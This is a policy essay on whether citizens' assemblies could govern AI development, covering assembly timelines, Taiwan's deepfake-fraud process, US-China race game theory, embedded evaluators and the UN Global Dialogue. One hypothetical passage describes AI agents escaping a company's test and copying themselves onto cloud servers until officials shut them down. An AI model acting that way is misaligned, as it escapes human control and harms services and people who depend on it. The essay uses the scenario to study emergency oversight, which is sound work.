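France's climate convention shows how long a thorough process can take. President Macron announced it in April 2019, and it first met that October. Its 150 members met for seven weekends and produced 149 proposals, as Vergne recounts in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*. They finished in June 2020, after delays caused by strikes and the pandemic. Macron replied eight days later, but parliament took another year to pass the resulting law.

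Other assemblies have moved faster. The 2021 Global Assembly took about five months from the draw of places to the final text. The recent EU panel on democracy held its three sessions within three months, The Brussels Times reports. In Snohomish County, Washington State, 40 residents met over three weekends to decide how their local government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 recommendations after more than 1,000 hours of collective work, which is about 25 hours each.

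The table shows estimates of how long a first global assembly on one specific AI question would take if organisers prepare the briefing while they recruit.

| Step | Ordinary | Fast | What the faster version gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the mandate, the money and the duty to respond | 13 weeks | 4 weeks | Governments that need longer to sign |
| Finding hosts, recruiting candidates and holding the draws | 13 weeks | 6 weeks | People nobody in the organisers' networks knows |
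| Learning and discussion | 13 weeks | 4 weeks | Members' own questions, and time to change their minds |
| Final draft, fact-checking, translation and vote | 4 weeks | 1 week | Comparison of the text across languages |
| Official response | 9 weeks | 4 weeks | Agreement between ministries on costly proposals |
| Total | 52 weeks | 19 weeks | |

An ordinary assembly commissioned on the day Landemore and Tang published their essay would get its official response in late September 2027, just after Amodei's six to twelve months run out. The time horizon would slightly more than double during a fast assembly, compared with growing eightfold during an ordinary one.

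Recruitment is the worst stage to shorten. Even with three months, some hosts in 2021 resorted to recruiting friends, and a host with six weeks would have less time to knock on strangers' doors.

Cutting learning time does more harm in a global assembly than in a county one. If an interpreter repeats each speech after the speaker, 25 hours of meetings leave only about 12 or 13 hours for the speakers themselves. Fitting the 2021 global assembly's 68 hours into four weeks would take 17 hours a week, which people with jobs or small children could manage only with leave and generous pay. Members would also have less time between sessions to talk to their families, or to notice that a witness had persuaded them with a bad argument.

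Meeting online saves the weeks that visas and travel would take. The British think tank Demos tried it in three sessions on social care with 41 residents of the London borough of Camden. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that participants liked the sessions and got to know each other, but that they first needed to see each other's faces. Several wanted video in the audio-only discussions. Demos ran the trial itself, and the subject was an easy one for neighbours to discuss. Strangers from China and the United States would find it harder to build trust over a poor connection that may not carry video.

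Vergne suggests saving time with parallel juries, each studying one part of the problem, and a final jury to settle conflicts between them. This could suit separate questions but works less well when the questions depend on each other. A safety jury might vote for a year's delay without having heard from the jury on jobs and medicine what people would lose by waiting, and the final jury would then have to learn both subjects.

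The official response is the safest step to shorten, because ministries can start work on it while members are still drafting their recommendations. Most of the other time savings come from settling the mandate and recruiting members in advance.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore would start with the fastest method and let slower ones correct it. Her August plan has three tiers:

1. AI models consult as many people as possible through the companies' chatbots. Within months, they produce an interim statement of what people want AI to do and never do, with separate results for each region so that disagreements remain visible.
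2. People deliberate with each other online in real time, with AI facilitators. They test the first draft and can replace its recommendations.
3. Countries and regions hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A final global assembly then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier texts.

The first tier gives the world at least a draft if time runs out. Otherwise, the slower tiers take over before anyone treats the draft as final. Landemore cites a project by Anthropic as evidence that the first tier is practical. In one week in 2025, an AI interviewer asked nearly 81,000 users of the company's model Claude, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

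The interviews are strong evidence that this method can reach many people. With so many answers, random error on a yes-or-no question would be about a third of a percentage point. But the participants were Claude users who chose to take part, and a large sample does not remove that bias. They also talked to a machine and never to each other, so nobody had to answer another participant's objections. Reporting the findings also takes longer than collecting the answers. Anthropic published its findings in March 2026, months after the interviews.

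*California wants to hear from you* (Cosio Moreno and Krumrei, 2026) describes a state programme that follows the same steps on a smaller scale. It opened an online consultation on AI and jobs in May, with live discussions among a smaller group to follow later in the summer. In the programme's first round, on recovery from the Los Angeles fires, residents left comments between March and August 2025. The first stage alone stayed open for about five months, even though it covered a local subject in one state and had a working platform. Landemore's "within months" is possible for the whole world, but only if organisers ask very few questions.

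The first tier suits the questions she gives it, because the question of which uses to forbid stays relevant for years. It would be a poor way to set the pace of training, because people need to study that issue before they can judge it. The World Values Survey comparison suggests that the draft may also reflect the values of the models that write it.

A more serious problem is that an early draft can be hard to replace. An assembly on the environment in the early 1970s would probably have put smog first and treated the warming climate as a distant problem, and governments could have cited its report for years. Landemore expects the slower tiers to correct such mistakes, but she says they would take several years, and at a four-month doubling time, two years bring a 64-fold change. By then, companies would have built products around the first draft. An expiry date for each tier's text would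 help, because its supporters would have to win the argument again.

### Taiwan's assembly on deepfake fraud

In 2024 Taiwan took a problem from public consultation to law in a few months. Fraudsters were using AI to make online advertisements in which famous people appeared to recommend investments. According to Tang, then the digital minister, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do. It then selected 447 people to match the population.

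They met online for a day that March in 44 groups of about ten. As Tang explains, an AI system in each virtual room transcribed and summarised the discussion, limited interruptions to five seconds and encouraged quiet members to speak. Each group had to find ideas that all its members could accept, and only those went forward. In July parliament passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements and makes them liable for some victims' losses if they fail in their duties.

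The Taiwanese case is the best evidence that a lottery-selected group can deal with an AI problem quickly, but conditions were unusually good. Nearly everyone dislikes fraud, and members had seen the advertisements themselves, so they needed little briefing. They shared a language and a government, and the ministry that convened them could help draft the bill. Taiwan had also passed a similar rule for investment advertisements in 2023, so the members were recommending an approach the government already favoured.

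The rule that everyone must be able to live with a proposal also filters out controversial ideas, as Tang acknowledges. If 90% of people can accept a proposal and nobody changes their mind, the chance that a random table of ten has no objector is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If only 70% can accept it, the chance is under 3%, and only about one of the 44 tables would send it forward. Rules against fraud can pass under these conditions, but a firm limit on AI training probably could not, even if a large majority supported it. A global assembly that had to work quickly could therefore copy Taiwan's recruitment and technology but would need a different voting rule.

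### A body that is already sitting

A standing body could skip the two slowest preparatory steps, agreeing the mandate and choosing members, which would cut the ordinary calendar from 52 weeks to 26 and the fast one from 19 to 9. In German-speaking Belgium, the council that chooses subjects for assemblies has 24 members who serve for 18 months. A third of them leave every six months, so new members can learn from experienced colleagues. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* (Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, 2025) also discusses Paris, which has had a standing citizens' assembly since 2021.

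Every two years, the new members of Frazier's proposed American council could keep, amend or replace the AI constitutions their predecessors chose, giving them a regular chance to correct mistakes.

Companies would know the names of a permanent assembly's members and have months to befriend them, which would weaken the lottery's protection against capture. Members' knowledge would also go out of date. If AI's time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about 23-fold over an 18-month term, so an introductory briefing would not be enough. Organisers could keep a trained reserve instead. They might recruit 300 people, update their briefing every few months, and draw 100 of them by lot when a question arises. Companies would then have to court all 300, two-thirds of whom would not vote. But members who gave up evenings for a year without being called might drop out.

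A global standing body is also slow to create. In January 2024 Landemore wrote that plans were under way to launch one at a UN summit that September. Six months after the launch, Patel and Wilson still described it as being set up. A quicker option, suggested in Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024), is a body that pays existing assemblies to take on AI questions. A standing climate assembly, for example, could consider AI's environmental effects. Its members would already know each other and have translators, but organisers would have recruited them for a different subject, perhaps with a quota for opinions on climate and none for opinions on AI.

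### Limits agreed in advance

Even a standing body cannot meet in the first hours of an emergency, so its members would have to decide a lot in advance, as the earlier example of a 72-hour shutdown shows.

Members would first need to decide what counts as a reason to act. If officials received 20 alerts a year and only one was real, shutting down a company's agents for three days after every alert would mean 60 days without service to stop one attack. If an evaluator could rule out 18 of the 19 false alarms within four hours, waiting for the evaluation would reduce this to two shutdowns and six days, but the real attack would have four more hours to spread. Members in this example choose to wait, unless the agents have reached a hospital, a power grid or a bank. They also require a judge's approval for any shutdown longer than 72 hours.

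At 2 a.m. one Saturday, a cloud company in São Paulo notices unknown programs copying themselves onto 40 of its servers. It traces them to an American AI company's test and alerts officials in both countries. No hospital, grid or bank is involved, so the officials wait. At 5.30 an evaluator inside the AI company confirms that the company's agents have escaped, and at 6 an American official orders it to stop all agents running on the same model.

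By Monday evening, the company has closed the route the agents used, but investigators have checked only 29 of the 40 servers. The company wants its service back. Because the 72 hours end at 6 on Tuesday morning, the official asks a judge for four more days, and the judge agrees. The official publishes the reasons for the shutdown that Friday, within the week the rule allows.

Three months later, the members review what happened. The official followed the rule, but the order also stopped a scheduling agent at a hospital in Ohio, and the hospital had to postpone 60 operations. Nobody had told the members that hospitals ran agents on the same model. They amend the rule so that a customer providing an essential service gets two hours to switch to a backup, provided its own agents show no sign of the fault.

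The arrangement worked only because an American official had legal power over the company. Brazilian officials could only have disconnected the 40 servers. A global assembly's rule would therefore need a law behind it in each country that hosts a frontier company. The rule would also need an expiry date, since a four-hour wait that is reasonable this year could be too long for faster agents next year.

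Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that improves itself is another rule of this kind. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. An assembly could decide what the agency must see before ending the wait, without meeting for every new model.

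### Needing time to decide about time

The case for an assembly on the pace of AI development looks circular. Landemore and Tang want the assembly to help rivals slow down, but a first assembly needs about a year, and the rivals might have to slow down for it to finish in time. If the United States and China could agree on that interim slowdown by themselves, they would already have much of the trust the assembly is meant to provide.

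A short slowdown needs less trust than a long one only if it reduces the loss from slowing down alone proportionally more than the gain from slowing down together. In the earlier stag hunt, each government had to be more than 75% sure that its rival would slow down too, because it stood to lose 3 by slowing down alone and to gain only 1 from a joint slowdown (3 divided by 3 + 1). If a three-month slowdown cut both figures to a tenth, the threshold would still be 75%. A proportionally larger drop in the loss is plausible for the United States if its lead is longer than three months, but less so for China, which would risk falling further behind.

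The companies could also make time for the assembly by waiting before they use a new model, but this would delay their research by less than the length of the wait. If a company's researchers work twice as fast with its newest model as with no AI, and 1.5 times as fast with the previous one, then during a 90-day wait they do the equivalent of 135 days of unaided work instead of 180. Once they have the new model, they can make up the missing 45 days in about 22, so the wait delays the company by about three weeks. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by three or four days. Even three 90-day waits a year would delay it by less than ten weeks, about half the time the fast assembly needs.

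Governments could break the circle by setting a temporary limit first and letting the assembly decide whether to keep it. The public would then not choose the pace from the beginning, and the plan depends on a government willing to act. Another option is to accept that the first assembly will come too late for the next models and have it decide the rules for later ones. That is safe only if the next models turn out not to be dangerous.

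### Who gains from waiting

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Pacing AI development would help such institutions keep up, and in September Amodei wrote that it would bring "more time for the necessary public deliberations". But that September essay, as quoted in The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, also gives the slowness of lawmaking as a reason for companies to set standards together in the meantime. Public deliberation will nearly always be slower than a company, so companies will nearly always write the first rules if speed decides who does.

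Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not be trusted to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. If a company delayed its work to give an assembly time, the assembly would also have trouble checking that the delay was real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. Embedded evaluators could check such dates, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators all the access they were promised.

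People who want the benefits of AI soon may see an assembly as a way to hold up progress while appearing democratic. Delay can do real harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would produce a cure for an illness that kills 100,000 people a year, delaying it by a year could lead to that many deaths. People who want limits on AI worry instead that a government opposed to regulation could announce an assembly, praise it, and put off every bill for a year because the members have not finished.

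DemocracyNext thinks deliberation may slow things down "just enough" for decisions to be legitimate and take account of safety. Whether it does depends on what companies are allowed to do while the assembly meets. If they can train whatever they like until the vote, they benefit from delay and have a reason to ask for more witnesses and longer briefings. People who want AI stopped have the same incentive if training above a certain limit has to wait for the vote.

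The mandate should therefore fix both the end date and what happens if members miss it. Governments could, for example, impose a limit on companies for 26 weeks that lapses unless a majority of members votes to keep it. Companies would then gain from a late vote, so the organisers would need to refuse extensions, even for good reasons such as an important new test result. Parliaments should keep working on their own bills in the meantime. A minister should not use an assembly on training limits as an excuse to postpone a bill on chatbots for children.

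## Whether companies and governments would act on the result

Even if the assembly votes on time, companies and governments still have to carry out its decision. A company would have to postpone a training run while its competitors might be starting theirs, and its government would have to allow the delay. Landemore and Tang think companies and governments would do this out of self-interest, without a world authority to force them, if each could be sure the others would too.

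### Two races and two games

Landemore and Tang see a race between companies inside a race between Washington and Beijing. A truce between the governments would remove the American companies' best excuse for resisting rules at home. Landemore and Tang think both races are stag hunts, not prisoner's dilemmas. The earlier example began as a stag hunt. A joint slowdown was worth 4 to each side, racing 3 and slowing down alone 0, so slowing down was the better choice only for a government more than 75% sure that its rival would slow down too. When racing against a slowing rival was worth 5 instead, racing was always the better choice, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma.

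Cooperation in a stag hunt gets harder as the number of players grows. Suppose five companies have to slow down together, and the effort fails if any one of them doesn't. If a company thinks each of the other four has a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the rest, the chance that all four do is only 66% (0.9^4). The company would have to be about 93% sure of each one for slowing down to be worthwhile.

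A prisoner's dilemma is less hopeless when the rivals play it repeatedly. Suppose each government gets 4 in a round when both keep their word, 3 when both race, and 5 when it alone cheats, and that both race for good once either has cheated. A government that cheats gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so it does better by keeping its word if it gives each round more than half the weight of the one before. Inspectors help because a round lasts only until somebody notices the cheating, and they can notice it sooner. But if a government could win the whole race in one undetected round, as President Trump seems to believe, the threat of losses in later rounds would not deter it.

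Whether governments are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma also depends on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose a government that races while its rival slows down has a chance r of causing a disaster, which would reduce its payoff from 5 to 0. Its expected payoff is then 5(1 − r), which is less than the 4 it would get by slowing down too if r is above 20%. A government that puts the risk above 20% is therefore in a stag hunt, while one that puts it at 2% is in a prisoner's dilemma. Landemore and Tang assume that the risk is large. If they are right, strong evidence of the danger could do more to slow the race than a trusted witness, and members of a citizens' assembly have no special ability to provide that evidence.

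### Which game the companies and the governments are in

Companies are more tempted to race when others slow down, because a company with a better model can take its rivals' customers. That looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic's six-week delay doesn't quite fit, since it didn't wait for others to go first, but a six-week delay costs a company much less than a two-year one.

The American government can also change the payoffs for American companies. If every company that races has to pay a fine worth 2, racing is worth 3 to a company if its rival slows down and 1 if its rival races. With two companies, slowing down is then the better choice for a company that is more than 50% sure the other will slow down too. If evaluators catch only half of the companies that race, the fine has to be worth 4 to have the same effect. Eunews reports that Amodei thinks rules covering every American frontier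 company would work best, with voluntary coordination until they pass.

Congress already has several AI bills to choose from. According to an opinion piece in The Business Times, *大型科技公司不应单方面决定公众将承担哪些人工智能风险* ("Big technology companies should not decide alone which AI risks the public will bear"), Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim want a safety board in the Commerce Department that could assess models before their release. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley want the law to treat AI systems as products, so that people can sue over harm the systems cause. President Trump has threatened to veto any AI bill he disagrees with, and a global assembly would not change the number of votes Congress needs to override him.

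No court or legislature can bind both the US and Chinese governments, so they need assurance about each other more than the companies do, but their payoffs seem less suited to it. GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026) reports the view of the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who spoke to officials around the UN General Assembly in September. He found Chinese officials confident that they were leading the race with cheaper technology. Hendrix recounts that Trump told reporters the same month that America was leading and that he wanted to keep it that way. If both sides think they are ahead, both have a reason to expect more from racing. Bremmer concluded that neither was willing to slow down, although they had just agreed to open a channel on AI.

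China may value a joint slowdown at less than 4. Amodei wants America to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips because he thinks a wider lead gives democratic countries more room to pace themselves and a stronger position in later talks. For China, slowing down on those terms could mean agreeing to stay second. If it valued that outcome at 2, it would race even if it were certain that America would keep its word. America would have to offer something in return, perhaps chips or a share of the benefits, for anyone's testimony to matter.

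### What embedded evaluators can verify

Companies have begun to build one part of Landemore and Tang's plan, verification. An evaluator with an employee's access could read training plans, attend safety meetings and question engineers without giving notice. The evaluator could start by examining the company's chips to check whether it had kept to a limit on training.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. Its logs show 55 million used to answer customers' requests and 12 million used for research within the limit. That leaves 5 million unexplained, some of which is idle time. If a forbidden run needs 40 million chip-hours, the company would need eight months to hide one in the unexplained hours. The evaluator would therefore have to keep a running total of those hours, compare the logs with electricity bills and look for training recorded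 as customer service.

Evaluators can check only the data centres they know about, in companies that let them in. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, so inspectors admitted to both countries could cover about nine-tenths of that computing power. However, no Chinese company appears to have matched the pledge that Anthropic and OpenAI made, and evaluators inside those two companies would not see a secret government project in either country.

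The US government's arrangements deal more with the release of models than with their training. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can voluntarily give officials up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. By the time officials see a model, the company has already trained it and may have been using it internally for months.

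### What an assembly adds to inspectors

Landemore and Tang doubt that a rival would believe evaluators who work on the companies' terms. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much independence matters. Suppose the Chinese government thinks there is a 60% chance that American companies are keeping to an agreed limit, and evaluators then report that they are. It expects evaluators to report this 95% of the time if the companies are complying. If the companies are cheating, it expects the same report 70% of the time from evaluators the companies hire and 20% of the time from independent ones. The report would then raise its estimate that the companies are complying from 60% to about 67% if the companies hired the evaluators, and to about 88% if the evaluators were independent.

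| Who reports that the companies are complying | Beijing's confidence before | Beijing's confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators hired by the companies | 60% | 67% |
| Independent evaluators | 60% | 88% |

Only the independent report raises Beijing's confidence above 75%. If assembly members read the hired evaluators' report and endorse it, Beijing's confidence should stay at 67%, because the members have seen nothing the evaluators hadn't already seen. To raise it, the assembly would have to make the evaluators harder to corrupt, for instance by appointing them, controlling their pay and hearing their complaints when a company refuses access.

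An international agency could also serve as a neutral witness, and rivals have managed without one. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each sent inspectors they trusted to the other's bases and factories, and the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. The Chinese government would probably trust Chinese engineers inspecting a Californian data centre more than an assembly whose 17 Chinese members it had not chosen.

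So the assembly has a better case as the source of the standard that inspectors apply than as a witness to compliance, where it is not essential. Tanner and colleagues report that the co-chairs of the UN scientific panel declined to recommend policies because they thought it would politicise the panel's evidence. Someone still has to decide how much risk to accept. If either Washington or Beijing wrote the standard, the other would suspect a trick. Assembly members drawn from the US, China and 100 other countries could propose a standard that neither government had written. The two governments could then negotiate over that text, though they would still need a reason to negotiate.

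An assembly could also make it politically riskier for leaders to break a promise, by telling the public that they had. This works better in the United States, where a president who ignored the finding might lose votes, than in China, where leaders control most of what the public reads about it. The American government might be less willing to take part because it would face the greater risk.

### What governments did with earlier assemblies

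Governments have sometimes acted on assemblies' recommendations when doing so was politically difficult. One Project credits Ireland's assemblies with breaking decades of deadlock on marriage equality and abortion. Ireland's constitution had protected the life of the unborn equally with that of the mother since 1983, and few politicians wanted to take up the subject. The government set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a Supreme Court judge, which spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017. In April 2017, 64% of the members voted to allow abortion for any reason in early pregnancy.

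A parliamentary committee then studied the recommendations and reached a similar but narrower position, with a 12-week limit. In May 2018, voters repealed the constitutional ban by 66% to 34%, and parliament passed the law that December. People with recognised authority took each of these steps, and because of the referendum, the assembly's decisions never had to be binding. Ministers also wanted a way to act without appearing to have chosen the answer, and the assembly gave them one.

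Irish voters do not always approve amendments that grow out of a citizens' assembly. In March 2024, 68% voted against an amendment on family and 74% against one on care, both of which had grown out of a later assembly on gender equality. The government had weakened the assembly members' wording on care, so it is unclear how the original would have done.

France's climate convention had a broader task, and the president promised to pass on its proposals "without filter". Reporterre, a French environmental news site, reviewed all 149 in March 2021, while parliament was considering the climate bill.

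| What the government had done, by Reporterre's count | Share of proposals | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted them unchanged | 10% | 15 |
| Weakened or altered them | 37% | 55 |
| Dropped them | 53% | 79 |

*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which argues for government by lottery, says more than 60% of the proposals were implemented. Reporterre's figures reach only 47%, even if every weakened proposal counts as implemented. Later measures may explain some of the gap, and Reporterre, which is sympathetic to the environmental movement, may have counted strictly. The share also depends on judgement, because a weakened proposal can be counted as either implemented or refused. For example, members wanted to end domestic flights on routes where a train takes less than four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours, and the ban removed three routes when it took effect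 in 2023.

At their last meeting, in February 2021, the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for its response. Macron's "without filter" promise was more than he could deliver, because ministers still had to agree on a bill and parliament had to vote for it. He had also promised a referendum on adding the climate to the constitution, but dropped it when the two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording. A governing coalition for an AI assembly would face the same difficulty in every parliament that had to legislate.

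The Conference on the Future of Europe, which ran from 2021 to 2022, is closer to a global assembly because it included people from many countries. Organisers drew 800 people by lot from across the EU and divided them into four panels. After further work with politicians, the conference adopted 49 proposals containing more than 300 measures. Several would reduce the number of decisions that a single government can veto. The European Parliament asked for a convention to change the EU's treaties. On the day the conference closed, 13 governments published a statement against rushing into treaty change, and EU leaders do not appear to have called a convention since.

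The European Commission made citizens' panels a regular part of its work because it could do so without asking the EU's 27 national governments. But ending national vetoes would have required every government to agree. A recommendation that the United States and China restrain themselves faces the same obstacle, since the governments that would lose power have to approve it.

National and European cases may make the record look worse than it is. In 2020 the OECD had data on implementation for 55 deliberative processes, many of them local. In about three-quarters of them, the authority had carried out more than half of the recommendations. That share may be high partly because a city council that asks residents about a park can usually do what they suggest, and because organisers are more likely to keep records of a success.

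Support can also disappear between assemblies. Swissinfo reported in April 2026 that Geneva had cancelled an assembly and that Germany had abolished its participation unit. A global assembly on AI would depend on many governments, and some would be replaced before its members finished one cycle of advice and review.

### Promises, purchases and reputation

Companies and governments have made several promises on AI this year, but none of those in the table requires anyone to respond to a global assembly.

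| Who | What they have promised | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Lasting access for outside evaluators | Who appoints the evaluators and sets their thresholds |
| The six companies in the White House accord | Internal teams, external auditors and minimum controls | What happens to a company that breaks its word |
| The United States and China | A channel for AI incidents, and a dialogue | Whether either will slow down |
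| UN member states | A second meeting on AI governance in May 2027 | Who would carry out anything they agree on |
| Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others | Backing for a standing global assembly, first on climate | Whether they would respond to it on AI |

A duty to respond would be the easiest promise to add. In German-speaking Belgium, the parliament must explain why it rejects a citizens' assembly's recommendation and later report to the assembly's members on what it has done. A group of willing governments could copy this for a global assembly. To avoid replies that commit nobody, each government could say which recommendations it has the power to carry out. Ireland, for example, can decide which AI systems its public services may buy, though it cannot stop a training run in California.

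Members can also make their recommendations easier to adopt by drafting them with officials, because they learn early which ministry would object and why. Claudia Chwalisz's essay on the standing assembly in Paris, in the collection by Barry and colleagues, draws lessons from a collaborative drafting process. Working together also gives officials a chance to talk members out of recommendations, so a global assembly would need to publish what changed and at whose request.

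Public purchasing puts more pressure on companies because they want the contracts. Frazier's council would use it in the United States, but the current administration uses it against AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders agencies to end contracts with companies that do so repeatedly. A company that adopted an assembly's restrictions on military use could therefore lose government contracts.

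Other countries could act together. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members to admit companies to their combined markets only after testing and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed closer coordination and an international AI agency. These countries could make an assembly's safety standard the condition of entry without needing US permission.

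This would put more pressure on releases than on training. A company could keep its strongest model for its own research and sell an older one in India. The countries would also have to keep acting together while each was tempted to admit the best models first, which is another stag hunt. The EU has recently moved the other way by postponing its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months.

Companies could bind themselves to the assembly's result. Patel and Wilson mention a proposal by the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras to give workers and investors a significant role in AI companies' decisions, but say it needs companies willing to champion it. Employees would be useful allies for an assembly because they would notice before any outsider if their company broke a limit.

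A company could also back its promise with a deposit that it would lose if caught breaking a limit. Suppose breaking the limit would earn the company $2 billion and evaluators would catch it half the time. It could give $5 billion to independent trustees, who would return the money after two years if nobody had found a breach. Cheating would then cost the company $2.5 billion on average, more than it would earn. Such a deposit would be a much better sign of intent than a chief executive welcoming the assembly's report, but no company appears to have offered one.

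Landemore relies on reputation to get companies and governments to follow her proposed global AI constitution, which she models on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. But governments adopted that declaration themselves, in 1948, by 48 votes to none with eight abstentions. The two treaties that turned its principles into legal duties did not take effect until 1976. China signed the one on civil and political rights in 1998 and still does not appear to have ratified it.

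A text without legal force can still help people who want to use it. In 1975, the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki accords, which included promises on human rights. The next year, dissidents in Moscow founded a group to record violations. The authorities jailed many members, but the group's reports gave foreign governments violations to raise at every later meeting. An AI text would need equally precise promises, and people inside the companies or governments who were prepared to report when those promises were broken. It would also need to work much faster than the human rights treaties, which took 28 years.

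### The UN Dialogue and the Citizens' Track

Campaigners have put most of their effort into the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, and it first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil-society groups. The White House sent a senior adviser, who stressed growth and AI adoption.

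The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could offer an assembly little besides attention. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe it as a format for exchanging views and evidence, not for negotiating binding treaties. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget, so it depends on voluntary contributions. Camelli and de Mooij would like governments to use it to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models. An assembly's judgement about acceptable risk could have a clear place in that framework if governments agreed to write one.

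The usual obstacle to government action is getting states to agree. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, as saying that finding agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". In the consultations before the July meeting, governments were the only group to rank building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A recommendation to slow AI development would therefore go to many governments that were hoping to speed it up.

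Nine months before the first meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI, Davies and Colom (2025) argued in *The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Must Give Citizens a Real Seat* that the Dialogue could add citizens' voices to a crowded calendar of AI events. Citizens' Track on AI grew out of this campaign to give citizens a place in the Dialogue. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* (2026) presents as its precedent a similar track on climate, launched at the COP30 conference.

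The campaign mainly asks for "docking points", fixed places in an official process where delegates hear and consider the results of public deliberation. The Citizens' Track on AI white paper also asks funders to pay for local assemblies on AI and for the staff who would connect them to global meetings. In September 2026, the campaign held workshops to design a toolkit for local organisers. The campaign claims in the white paper that participation overcomes geopolitical and corporate gridlock. Ireland's experience with assemblies supports that claim for domestic politics, but no assembly has yet led two rival powers to act.

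A docking point gives members a hearing but does not oblige delegates to act, and so far nobody with the power to make them act has joined the campaign. The launch co-organisers listed by Connected by Data include universities, research institutes and civil-society coalitions, but no government or AI company. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the July meeting, spoke of deliberately bringing in missing voices next time, according to a report by the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies and rights groups. This suggests that officials were not necessarily hostile, but López has finished her term, and new co-chairs will plan the next session.

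The second Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) expects the Dialogue's co-chairs to work towards common understandings on priorities, which would be more than the first meeting achieved. An assembly could finish in time for the Dialogue only on the fast calendar, which takes 15 weeks from the start of talks on its mandate to the members' vote, so those talks would have to begin by 18 January.

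May could also be the last chance, because Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more. An assembly might finish its report with no meeting left at which to present it. António Guterres, who endorsed the 2021 climate assembly, is also leaving office. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) consider the choice of his successor critical for the UN's work on AI. The new secretary-general could convene an assembly and promise to reply to it, or could let the idea drop without having to refuse it.

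The United States and China are also building their own organisations. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, has 24 signatories. Neither has a role for people chosen by lottery. The UN remains one of the few settings where both governments might hear the same assembly members speak, which is a reason to pursue the Dialogue despite its weakness.

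The AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 may be easier to influence. As host, Switzerland could put an assembly's report on the programme without asking 193 governments. The previous summit, in New Delhi, ended with a declaration that more than 90 countries signed, including China and the United States. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the summit set up no way to track whether anyone kept their voluntary commitments. Switzerland could fill that gap at little cost by giving assembly members an hour to question ministers and company heads about those commitments, and publishing the answers.

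### How an empty consultation looks

Wider access with no more influence is an early sign that governments and companies may not act on an assembly's result. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues found that governments had gradually opened AI summits to more researchers and campaigners, who still had little power over the agenda or the outcome. Similarly, in July the UN launched a commission on AI made up of more than 40 heads of state, UN officials and company executives. Stokel-Walker reports that civil-society groups attended the events in Geneva but had no seats on the commission. Organisers who invite assembly members to a summit should find out which meetings those members are barred from.

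In *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit*, Chagas (2026) writes that the Dialogue reaches organisations able to take part in international meetings, but not Brazil's quilombola communities, which were founded by people who escaped slavery and where some residents associate AI with surveillance. Chagas argues that without trust, participation becomes "decoration". A lottery could select someone from such a community, but she would have good reason to doubt the assembly if its only visible result was publicity.

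Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam, in the essays collected by Barry and colleagues, warn that online platforms can attract plenty of engagement without giving people real influence, unless institutions have committed to using the results. A convener that reports how many million people took part, but not what their input changed, shows this problem. Landemore's chatbot consultation would be especially prone to it because the number of participants would be so impressive.

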